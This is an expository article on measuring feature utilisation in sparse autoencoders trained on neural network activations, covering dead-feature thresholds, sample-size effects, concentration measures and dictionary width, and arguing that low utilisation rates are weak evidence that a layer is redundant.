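# Feature utilisation rates in sparse autoencoders: what they say about redundancy in a representation

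## Sparse autoencoders, active features and the claim about redundancy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It approximates each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long learned list. The list is called a dictionary and its entries are called features. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a grammatical form or a kind of visual texture. Usually, some features never fire on any input in the sample, and the utilisation rate is the share that do. Some researchers take a low rate as evidence that the larger network's representation is redundant, meaning roughly that the layer could hold more information than it does.

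### What a layer holds

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector at that layer, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$. People commonly call each coordinate a neuron. In BERT-base, an early language model from Google, $d$ is 768. Image models also produce activation vectors, either for patches of an image or for the whole image.

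Interpreting the vector one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons.

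Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first stated the idea in full in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Using those extra directions causes interference, because a concept that is present also registers faintly as other concepts. If each concept occurs rarely, though, such interference is rare too, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small errors.

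Elhage and colleagues showed this in a network that had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each concept absent from 80% of inputs), it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

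A layer that represents more concepts than it has dimensions uses those dimensions efficiently. But nobody has established that large language models work this way throughout. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition as a hypothesis for such models. They point out that neurons can respond to mixtures of concepts even when concepts do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition. So a layer might hold more concepts than dimensions or fewer, which is why counting features looks attractive.

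### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An ordinary autoencoder compresses a vector into a layer with far fewer dimensions and learns to reconstruct the original from it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns to reconstruct its input, but its middle layer may be wider than the input, provided that only a few of the layer's entries are nonzero at once, as *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) explains.

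Write $m$ for the dictionary width, the total number of features. The encoder computes one activation for each feature, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, v_i$$

Here $z \in \mathbb{R}^m$ holds the feature activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$, and $v_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when feature $i$ is active, and when it is, the feature adds a multiple of $v_i$ to $\hat{x}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero, and three versions of it are common.

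**ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU replaces negative values by zero. That alone leaves many small positive values, so training also penalises the sum of the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Because the penalty depends on the size of the activations as well as their number, training shrinks even those that should be large. The SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making every $z_i$ tiny and every $v_i$ long. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each $v_i$ at one.

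In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and the researcher sets L0, the number of features active on one input, directly by choosing $k$.

**JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i > 0$. A value above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero. Their reason was that a feature's encoder value is often low but still positive when its concept is absent, and plain ReLU lets those false alarms through. The loss penalises L0 itself:

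$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The number of active features changes in jumps as the threshold moves, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate how the expected loss changes with the threshold, using values that fall close to the threshold.

All three methods act on one input at a time, so none of them fixes how many of the $m$ features fire at least once across a whole dataset.

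### Two fractions that look alike

That difference separates two quantities that papers sometimes report side by side under the word "sparsity". The per-input active fraction is L0 (averaged over inputs) divided by $m$. The utilisation rate is the share of the $m$ features that fire on at least one input in the sample. Take two SAEs with ten features each, and run four inputs through both:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Per-input active fraction | Utilisation rate |
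|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A fires | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 20% | 30% |
| SAE B fires | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 | 20% | 80% |

Both are equally sparse on any one input. SAE A reuses the same three features, while SAE B brings in new ones each time. For a sample of $N$ inputs, the utilisation rate $U$ can lie anywhere between these limits:

$$\frac{L_0}{m} \;\le\; U \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{N L_0}{m}\right)$$

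Dividing the per-input active fraction by $U$ gives the average firing frequency of the features that fire at all, which is two thirds of inputs for SAE A and one quarter for SAE B.

In real SAEs, the share of features active on a single token can be far smaller than the utilisation rate. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They tested settings from 48 to 72 active features per token, less than half a percent of the dictionary, and reported a utilisation rate of 97.0%.

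### Three things called redundancy

The term "redundancy" is also unsettled. It covers at least three conditions, of which the first two are properties of the network and the third is a property of the SAE.

A layer's activations are low-rank when nearly all the variation in its activation vectors lies along relatively few directions, such as 50 in a layer with 1,000 dimensions. This is a geometric property of the set of vectors, and a researcher can measure it without training an SAE.

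Information is repeated when several neurons, or several layers, carry the same content, so that one can stand in for another. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for this in BERT in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They recorded every neuron's activations over a text of about 44,000 tokens, grouped neurons whose activations were correlated, kept one neuron at random from each group, and trained classifiers for a range of language tasks on the neurons that remained. They could discard 85% of the neurons without losing accuracy. But the setting that produced this figure allowed neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 to share a group, so many of the discarded neurons were unnecessary for the tasks without being copies of the ones kept.

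Redundant information can also be spread across many neurons. According to *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), a random tenth of the neurons in one layer of an image classifier was more than 90% similar to the whole layer, on a standard index of how alike two representations are. The classifier had been trained to resist adversarial images, and the effect was much weaker without that training. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller case, a group of six neurons tied to the pattern "an" plus a vowel. The experimenters tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. One neuron mattered most, but keeping it with any one of four of the other five was enough to hold the model's predictions fairly close to normal. The paper's term for this is "redundant voting".

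Repeated information lowers a representation's rank only in some cases. Two neurons whose activations are exactly proportional add only one direction between them, so perfect copying lowers the rank. But if two neurons can each support the same behaviour and otherwise vary independently, the rank stays the same.

Repetition may also reduce the number of features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained networks with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training and so favours storing information in more than one place. Their SAE-based count, which gives less weight to features that contribute little, fell by up to half. They suggest that each feature came to occupy several neurons, leaving space for fewer features, but they did not test this explanation separately. This is the best experimental support for reading a feature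 count as a sign of redundancy, although it comes from small networks on an artificial task. The result also compares networks under the same SAE settings, which is how Bereska and colleagues recommend using their count. They advise against treating it as the literal number of features in a network.

An SAE's dictionary may contain duplicate features, meaning several entries for the same thing. Barez and colleagues describe the usual check, looking for pairs of decoder directions that nearly coincide. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies a less obvious form called feature sharding, in which two features write almost the same direction but have different encoders, so each fires on a different part of the data. Both kinds of duplicate are properties of the dictionary and can appear whether or not the underlying layer is redundant.

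### The inference from few active features

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, make the inference about as directly as anyone has. To study how an image model distinguishes real faces from forged ones, they took the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, Alibaba's two-billion-parameter model for images and text, and adapted it to classify faces as real or fake. They then passed 250 real and 250 fake faces through it and recorded the activations at five layers, from an early one to the last before the output. They flattened each layer's output where necessary to get one vector per image per layer.

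Sahoo and Junkin trained a separate SAE for each layer with an L1 penalty ($\lambda = 10^{-3}$), for at most ten passes over the data. Unlike the SAEs above, these were narrower than the layer, with $m$ set to one eighth of $d$ and capped at 16,384. They call a feature active if its activation exceeds a small tolerance on at least one image. Depending on the layer, 10–30% of the features were active. They interpret the number of active features as "the effective dimensionality of the layer's representation after removing redundancies" and conclude that the layer is highly redundant.

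They therefore measured a utilisation rate over 500 images. The paper's main text also puts the fraction of features active per input at 5–15%, while an appendix gives a mean of 20.8%. If the 20.8% figure and the utilisation rate use the same tolerance, that figure cannot describe an SAE with a utilisation rate of 10%, because an SAE cannot have more features active on an average image than across all 500.

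The conclusion is about $d$, the number of dimensions in the layer, but the percentages are shares of $m$, the number of features in the SAE. Because $m$ was at most $d/8$, the number of active features could not have exceeded 12.5% of $d$ even if every feature had been in use. At 10–30% utilisation, it is at most 3.75% of $d$. Most of the gap between the number of active features and $d$ therefore comes from the choice of SAE width.

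The number of active features is also not a dimensionality in the ordinary geometric sense. At the width of 16,384 listed in the paper's appendix, 10–30% means roughly 1,600 to 4,900 active features, but 500 vectors can span at most 500 dimensions. Sahoo and Junkin do use a geometric measure elsewhere in the paper, the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to cover 95% of the variance. They applied it to how activations shift as they add blur, warping or other artefacts to a face, and mostly found between one and four components.

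They are not alone in linking few active features to a limited layer. Zeng and colleagues argue that a single layer contains only a limited number of factors for an SAE to separate, and that this helps to explain why wide dictionaries end up with many rarely active features. So the inference deserves a careful statement. Suppose that $A$ of the $m$ features fire on a sample. The claim is that the layer represents about $A$ distinct things on inputs of that kind, and that if $A$ is well below $d$, the layer has dimensions to spare. Getting from the count to that claim takes four premises:

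1. **The SAE had room for every feature.** The count can never exceed $m$. If the layer holds more than $m$ features, the SAE has to leave some out or merge them.
2. **Training used that room where the data called for it.** A silent feature has to mean that nothing remained for it to represent, and not that training failed to give it a job. The choice of method can matter a great deal here: on the same layer where their TopK SAE used 97.0% of its dictionary, Zeng and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE used 29.0%.
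3. **The sample was large enough.** A feature for something rare stays silent until the rare thing turns up.
4. **The active features are distinct.** Two entries for one concept add two to $A$.

A dictionary that is too narrow, poor training or a small sample each makes $A$ too low, so the layer looks more redundant than it is. Duplicate features make $A$ too high and can hide real redundancy.

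## Counting active features: sample size, thresholds and concentration

Adding inputs to a sample can raise the utilisation rate but never lower it. How quickly the rate climbs depends on how rare the features are. A feature for a common grammatical form may fire within the first hundred tokens, while one for a particular Norwegian town might need millions.

### How the rate grows with the sample

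Let $p_i$ be the firing frequency of feature $i$, meaning the share of all inputs on which it is active. On one random input, the feature stays silent with probability $1-p_i$. On $N$ independent inputs, it stays silent throughout with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so it fires at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$. Averaging over the $m$ features gives the expected utilisation rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(N)] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

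This requires independent inputs but not independent features, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$, so the chance that a feature never fires depends only on $pN$, the expected number of firings. A feature with one expected firing has a 63% chance of firing at least once, and a feature with three has a 95% chance. For the same reason, if a feature never fires on $N$ independent inputs, its frequency could still be as high as about $3/N$, at the usual 95% confidence.

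Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, none of them dead. Of these, 6,000 each fire on one token in 1,000, 3,000 on one in 100,000, and 1,000 on one in a million. The table shows how many features in each group are expected to fire at least once in samples of four sizes.

| Tokens in sample | Of 6,000 with $p=10^{-3}$ | Of 3,000 with $p=10^{-5}$ | Of 1,000 with $p=10^{-6}$ | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
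| 500 | 2,362 | 15 | under 1 | 24% |
| 12,288 | 6,000 | 347 | 12 | 64% |
| 122,880 | 6,000 | 2,122 | 116 | 82% |
| 10 million | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | nearly 100% |

A researcher who stopped at 12,288 tokens would report that more than a third of this dictionary was unused, although none of it is.

Sahoo and Junkin's rates of 10–30% came from 500 images. A much larger share of features was active on each input in their SAEs than in this one, so the first row can't be used to predict their result. Still, a feature that did not fire on any of the 500 images could fire on as many as 0.6% of faces.

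Feature frequencies in real dictionaries vary continuously instead of falling into three groups. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) found that frequencies in existing open-source SAEs roughly follow Zipf's law, with frequency falling as a power of a feature's rank. The fitted curve accounted for 98% of the variation overall, and for more than 99% among features ranked 100 to 20,000. If frequency were simply proportional to one over the rank, a sample ten times as large would reach features about ten times as far down the ranking. The measured utilisation rate would keep rising with sample size until every feature had been counted, so there would be no natural sample size at which to measure it.

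### Inputs that arrive together

Tokens in a sample are rarely independent. Words in a document share a subject, so a feature for maritime law may fire dozens of times in one document and then not at all in the next thousand.

Suppose a feature with $p=10^{-5}$ fires in only one document out of every 10,000, on 100 of that document's 1,000 tokens. The formula gives it a 71% chance of appearing in 122,880 tokens. But if those tokens come from 123 complete documents, the chance is $1-(1-10^{-4})^{123}$, or about 1.2%. For a feature like this, the number of documents matters far more than the number of tokens.

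One remedy is to take a few tokens from each of many documents. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Each case averaged 3,358 tokens, many of them from the images. After they removed boilerplate text and all but the last token of each image, 34.7 million tokens remained from 158,555 cases, or about 219 per case. To interpret the features, they picked 500,000 of these tokens at random, about three per case. If they had taken all the remaining tokens from each case, a sample of the same size would have covered only about 2,300 cases.

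The problem is more obvious outside language. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster. GraphCast represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, each with its own activation vector, so three snapshots of the weather supply 122,886 vectors. But some of the features they found follow the seasons, including one that is active in the northern winter. That feature might not activate in any of three snapshots from the same week in July. MacMillan and Ouellette used snapshots at six-hour intervals over 40 years.

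Their data also show that a feature's firing frequency depends on what counts as one input. In the records they used, mesh points without a tropical cyclone outnumbered those with one by about 10,000 to one, but every snapshot contained a cyclone. A feature that fired exactly where there was a cyclone would have a frequency of about $10^{-4}$ per mesh point and 100% per snapshot. Language researchers face the same choice between tokens and documents, and Sahoo and Junkin treated each image as one input by flattening it into a single vector.

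### Where to draw the line for "dead"

So far, a feature has counted as dead only if it never fires. Many researchers also treat features that fire very rarely as dead, and the choice of cut-off can affect the count more than the choice of SAE.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, by Riteng Zhang and Xiaoqian Wang, covers 610 SAEs of seven designs. Whatever the design, almost every feature fired at least once on about 122,000 tokens. The paper then counted a feature as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a thousand. By that standard, the median dead rate ranged from near zero for Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, to roughly 80%. Two variants of TopK had the highest rates. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so $k$ is only an average, and Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries together. For some of these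 SAEs, the utilisation rate on the same tokens is therefore nearly 100% if a feature only has to fire once, but about 20% if it has to fire on at least one token in a thousand.

Some of the variation between designs follows from arithmetic. The firing frequencies of all $m$ features add up to $L_0$, so the average frequency is $L_0/m$. In one of Zhang and Wang's settings, with $k=50$ and 65,536 features, the average feature fires on 0.076% of tokens, which is below the 0.1% cut-off.

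The same sum gives a minimum for the dead rate. At most $L_0/t$ features can have a frequency of $t$ or more, because otherwise their frequencies alone would add up to more than L0. So with a cut-off at $t$:

$$\text{dead rate} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{L_0}{t\,m}$$

With $k=50$, 65,536 features and a cut-off of $10^{-3}$, at least 24% of the dictionary must count as dead, whatever the data. The minimum is higher for wider dictionaries. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained a TopK SAE with $k=32$ and 131,072 features on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At least 76% of its features would count as dead at the same cut-off.

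This partly explains the ranking of designs. In Zhang and Wang's collection, the median share of the dictionary active on one token was 0.30% for BatchTopK and 0.49% for Matryoshka, against 17% for Gated SAEs. The designs with the most "dead" features were also the sparsest. Zhang and Wang suspect that the Gated SAEs were so dense because of training settings borrowed from other models, rather than the design itself. If they are right, the low dead rate of Gated SAEs is also partly due to those settings.

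One advantage of a frequency cut-off is that the rate settles down as the sample grows. In the example above, 60% of the features have a frequency of at least $10^{-4}$, so a researcher who applied that cut-off would get about 60% on 12,288 tokens, on 122,880 and on 10 million. But the sample needs to be large enough for the cut-off to make sense. On 12,288 tokens, a frequency of $10^{-4}$ amounts to 1.2 firings, and on 500 inputs a single firing is a frequency of 0.2%.

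Counting the features that never fire on a small sample is like applying a loose frequency cut-off. Zhang and Wang point this out about their own search for duplicate features, which used only about 12,000 tokens and excluded any feature that stayed silent. They estimate that this was roughly equivalent to a cut-off of $10^{-4}$, and warn that the resulting dead rates can differ from those on the larger sample, even for the same SAE.

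A high cut-off can discard good features just because they are rare. The hypothetical cyclone feature would count as dead at a cut-off of $10^{-3}$. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activation vectors from 16,384 known directions, called ground-truth features, whose firing probabilities fall from 0.4 to 0.0005 along a Zipf-like curve. An SAE feature that perfectly tracked one of the rarest would fire on one input in 2,000, so it would also count as dead.

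Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call a feature dead only if it never fires across the evaluation set, and they regard dead features as wasted capacity. This is reasonable on their benchmark, where a feature with frequency 0.0005 has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples. In real text, nobody knows how rare a worthwhile feature can be, so one that never fires in a sample may not be wasted.

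Other papers use standards that are harder to compare. Bouzid and colleagues needed enough examples of each feature firing for a language model to describe it and for them to test the description. On their 500,000 tokens, 16,299 of 16,384 features (99.5%) met this standard. It is stricter than requiring a single firing, but their SAE had an average of 256 features active per token, so an average feature would fire about 7,800 times in the sample. A high pass rate was therefore to be expected.

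Training software often keeps its own count of dead features. Zhang and Wang's settings include a window of 1,000 training steps, or about 4.1 million tokens, and a threshold of $10^{-4}$. Chaudhry and colleagues also track dead features over a moving window during training. The dead-feature rate in a training log may therefore differ from the rate in a separate evaluation, even if both are correct.

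Counts of active features also use a cut-off on activation size. Sahoo and Junkin ignored activations below a small cut-off, and Zhang and Wang typically use $10^{-5}$. The cut-off makes little difference if the SAE sets most values to exactly zero, but it can change the count a lot if the SAE leaves many tiny positive values.

### Why the active fraction of a TopK SAE is fixed in advance

The per-input active fraction is easier to measure than the utilisation rate, but a small value can be mistaken for a finding about the network. In a TopK SAE, the fraction is $k/m$. With $k=32$, each input activates 0.69% of a 4,608-feature dictionary and 1.56% of a 2,048-feature dictionary. The second figure is higher only because the dictionary is smaller, so it doesn't show that the layer is richer.

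When Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M, a small language model, from three random starts, L0 was 32.0 each time for $k=32$ and 128.0 each time for $k=128$. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 127.8 for $k=128$. L0 can fall slightly below $k$ if fewer than $k$ features have a positive value on some inputs.

Unrelated networks can also have the same fraction of active features. The SAE for chest X-ray reports used BatchTopK, so the number of active features varied from token to token, but training held the average at 256 of 16,384. That is 1.56%, the same as for 32 of 2,048. One of MacMillan and Ouellette's weather SAEs, with $k=32$ and 4,096 features, had 0.78% active. Training the same SAEs on random noise would have given the same percentages, as long as enough features had positive values.

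In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, L0 depends on the data as well as on the strength of the penalty $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ can have a much larger effect than anything else. The Gated SAEs in Zhang and Wang's collection had a median L0 of 1,383, which was 127% of the number of dimensions in the layer, so they were hardly sparse. A difference in L0 between two layers is informative only if the researcher used the same $\lambda$ for both and the activations were on the same scale.

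### Weighing features by how much they contribute

The utilisation rate counts a feature that fired once the same as one that fires on nearly every token. A dictionary can contain many features of both kinds. In the most extreme SAE that Zhang and Wang examined, about 10% of the features fired on more than 90% of tokens.

One way to allow for this is the effective number of features, the entropy-based count that Bereska and colleagues used in their dropout experiments. Let $z_{i,s}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on input $s$, and let $q_i$ be that feature's share of all the activation in the sample:

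$$q_i = \frac{\sum_s z_{i,s}}{\sum_j \sum_s z_{j,s}}, \qquad F = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right)$$

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If $A$ features have equal shares, $F$ equals $A$. As the shares become more unequal, $F$ falls towards 1. Silent features have a share of zero, so they don't affect $F$.

Suppose four features are active, with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The large share adds 0.030 to the entropy and each small one adds 0.046, for a total of 0.168. The effective number of features is therefore $e^{0.168} \approx 1.18$, although all four count towards the utilisation rate.

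In one part of Pythia 70M, Bereska and colleagues found that 21,000 features fired but that the effective number was 5,600. The effective number also stopped rising after about 20,000 samples, which may be because rare features contribute so little activation. In the dictionary of 10,000 features, if every firing is equally strong, the 4,000 rarer features together supply only half a percent of the activation, so a sample of 12,288 tokens already gives an effective number close to the full value of about 6,200. This also means that a feature for a rare disease adds almost nothing to $F$, however clear its meaning.

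Bereska and colleagues calculate each feature's share from activations summed over the whole sample, so inputs with large activations count for more. Zhang and Wang calculate the shares on each input and then average them, which gives all inputs equal weight. Shares are comparable only if all the decoder directions have the same length, since a feature with a longer direction can contribute just as much with smaller activations.

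The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is another measure of concentration. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) gives the geometric definition. Sort the features from the smallest share to the largest, and plot the cumulative share of activation against the cumulative share of features. The coefficient is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal, which is where the curve would lie if all the shares were equal. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) has an equivalent formula for sorted values, which it applies to the scores linking a feature to words in the vocabulary. For $n$ activation shares that add up to one, it becomes:

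$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,q_{(i)} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

Here $q_{(1)}$ is the smallest share and $q_{(n)}$ is the largest. Equal shares give zero. The four features above give 0.72, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four features.

Unlike the effective number, the Gini coefficient depends on whether the silent features are included. If the same four features belong to a dictionary of 100 and the other 96 never fire, the coefficient over the whole dictionary is 0.99, while the effective number is still 1.2. The two versions are related through the utilisation rate:

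$$G_{\text{all}} = 1 - U\,(1 - G_{\text{active}})$$

A high coefficient over the whole dictionary can therefore mean that many features are silent, that a few active features dominate, or both. Knowing $U$ is enough to separate the two effects.

Chaudhry and colleagues report several of these measures for one layer of Pythia 70M, averaged over three random starts. They compared a TopK SAE with their own adaptive elastic net SAE, whose penalty adjusts to how active each feature has been. Both had 4,096 features, with about 128 active per token.

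| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rate | 88.0% | 96.9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.755 | 0.899 |
| Activation in the top 10% of features | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 90.4% | 85.4% |

The utilisation rates differ by only nine percentage points, but the TopK SAE is much more concentrated. If normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its maximum, $\ln m$, as it usually is, the effective number of features is about 530 for TopK and 1,770 for the other design. Silent features explain very little of the TopK SAE's high Gini coefficient. If 0.903 refers to the whole dictionary, the coefficient among the active features alone is still 0.89.

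Both SAEs describe the same layer, so the layer cannot explain the gap. The SAE that uses its features more evenly also has worse reconstructions, so it is not simply better. An effective number corrects the equal weighting in a raw count, but it still measures one SAE and depends on that SAE's training.

Activation is also often concentrated in a small share of the features. In the median SAE in Zhang and Wang's collection, 3.3% of the features supplied half of the total activation and 26.6% supplied nine tenths. An SAE can have a utilisation rate of 90% or more even when about a quarter of its features supply nearly all of the activation.

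### What a reported rate needs to state

Readers need the dictionary width $m$ and the average L0 to interpret a utilisation rate, because these two numbers limit what the rate could have been. The paper also has to define an active feature, including any threshold on activation size and any minimum frequency. Along with the total number of inputs, it should report what one input was, how many separate documents or images the inputs came from, and which dataset supplied them, since a feature for landscapes will look dead in a collection of faces.

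Reporting the rate at two or more sample sizes takes little extra work, because the researcher can draw the smaller samples from the largest one. If the rate is still rising at the largest size, some of the silent features are merely rare. An effective number, or a Gini coefficient that states whether it includes silent features, shows how evenly activity is spread across the active features.

A readable report for the example dictionary might be: "The SAE has 10,000 features, of which about 6 are active on an average token. We sampled 122,880 tokens, each from a different web page. On this sample, 82% of features had a nonzero activation at least once, compared with 64% on a random tenth of the tokens, and 60% were active on at least one token in 10,000."

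## Choosing the dictionary width, and whether there is a true number of features

A utilisation rate is the number of active features divided by the dictionary width $m$, which the researcher chooses before training. Widening the dictionary can raise the number of active features but lower the rate. The same layer can therefore look almost fully used or mostly redundant, depending on $m$.

### One layer at three widths

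*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. All three used the same L1 penalty and took activations from the middle of the model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. A feature counted as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary width | Dead features | Utilisation rate | Active features |
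|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 98% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 65% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 35% | 11.7 million |

All three rows describe the same layer. As the dictionary widened, the utilisation rate fell from 98% to 35% while the number of active features rose elevenfold, so neither rate can be a property of the layer alone. A reader who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that the layer had a use for every available feature, or, from only the last row, that two thirds of its capacity was redundant.

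The number of active features did not level off either. At both steps it grew roughly as $m^{0.7}$, or about 63% for each doubling of the width. Three rounded figures can't establish a curve, but if the layer had held three million features, with one dictionary entry for each, the count should have stopped near three million.

Some of the dead features may still have been useful. Fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, so the average feature in the widest SAE fired on fewer than nine tokens in a million, and much rarer features could have failed to fire in the sample by chance. The share of dead features also depends on how the SAE is trained. After Gao and colleagues changed the training method to keep features alive, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

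### Why the count keeps rising

Wider dictionaries have features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how wide the dictionary must be to have a feature for it. Their larger SAEs had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

Extra width also produces finer versions of features that a narrower dictionary already had, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. The layer may well distinguish all three, so neither count is wrong, but the count rose from one to three without any change in the layer.

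Sometimes the extra features carry no new information. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. It can also use nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine once the dictionary has room for them. With ten colours and ten shapes, the two solutions would have 20 and 100 features.

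*Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, also warns that a wider SAE may use some of its extra capacity to split or combine existing features instead of finding new ones. Most features fired less often in the wider dictionaries, which is partly unavoidable unless L0 grows as fast as the width.

Gao and colleagues describe the limit of this process. An infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a feature for every direction, but we would learn nothing about the layer from it. In two dimensions, for example, 360 features spaced one degree apart put every vector within half a degree of some feature, which gives an error below 1% of the vector's length. If the data pointed in all directions, every feature would be active on some inputs, whether there were 360 features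 or 3,600.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains that an L1 penalty pushes in the same direction. For example, two features along the axes reconstruct the vector $(3, 4)$ with activations of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7. A single feature pointing along the vector needs an activation of only 5. With unlimited width, one optimal solution therefore gives every data point its own feature.

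The exception is data that lie along a few rays from a common centre, because one feature can serve a whole ray. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 features on two-dimensional points arranged in a cross, and only four features became active, one for each arm. The low rate of 13% did reflect the structure of the data, but the number of active features still did not equal the number of dimensions, which was two. A larger penalty can also lower the count, because points close enough to the centre then activate no features.

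### The argument that a true number exists

Feature splitting suggests that the number of features depends entirely on the width. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of features lies behind the variation. They assume that a model's vector for an input $x$ has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

where no $z_i$ is negative and at most $K$ of them are nonzero on any input. The $M$ features in this sum are the atomic features, or atoms. Write $A$ for the matrix whose columns are the directions $a_i$. Peng and colleagues require that

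$$\lVert A v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This prevents two clearly different combinations of atoms from producing nearly the same vector.

Suppose also that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, at varied strengths. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary of this kind can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs. Gao and colleagues' infinitely wide dictionary violates the condition because its neighbouring directions are almost identical, so it is not a counterexample. But standard SAE training does not enforce the condition, so a real SAE may drift towards that limit.

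Their second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs with fewer than $M$ features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A well-trained SAE of width $m$ recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A wider dictionary leaves less in the tail, so $T(m)$ falls and rarer atoms pass the test. If prevalence falls with rank as $i^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the width doubles that number. The theorem assumes that every atom sometimes appears without each of the others, and that the SAE may use exactly $K$ features per input. Nobody knows $K$ for a real model.

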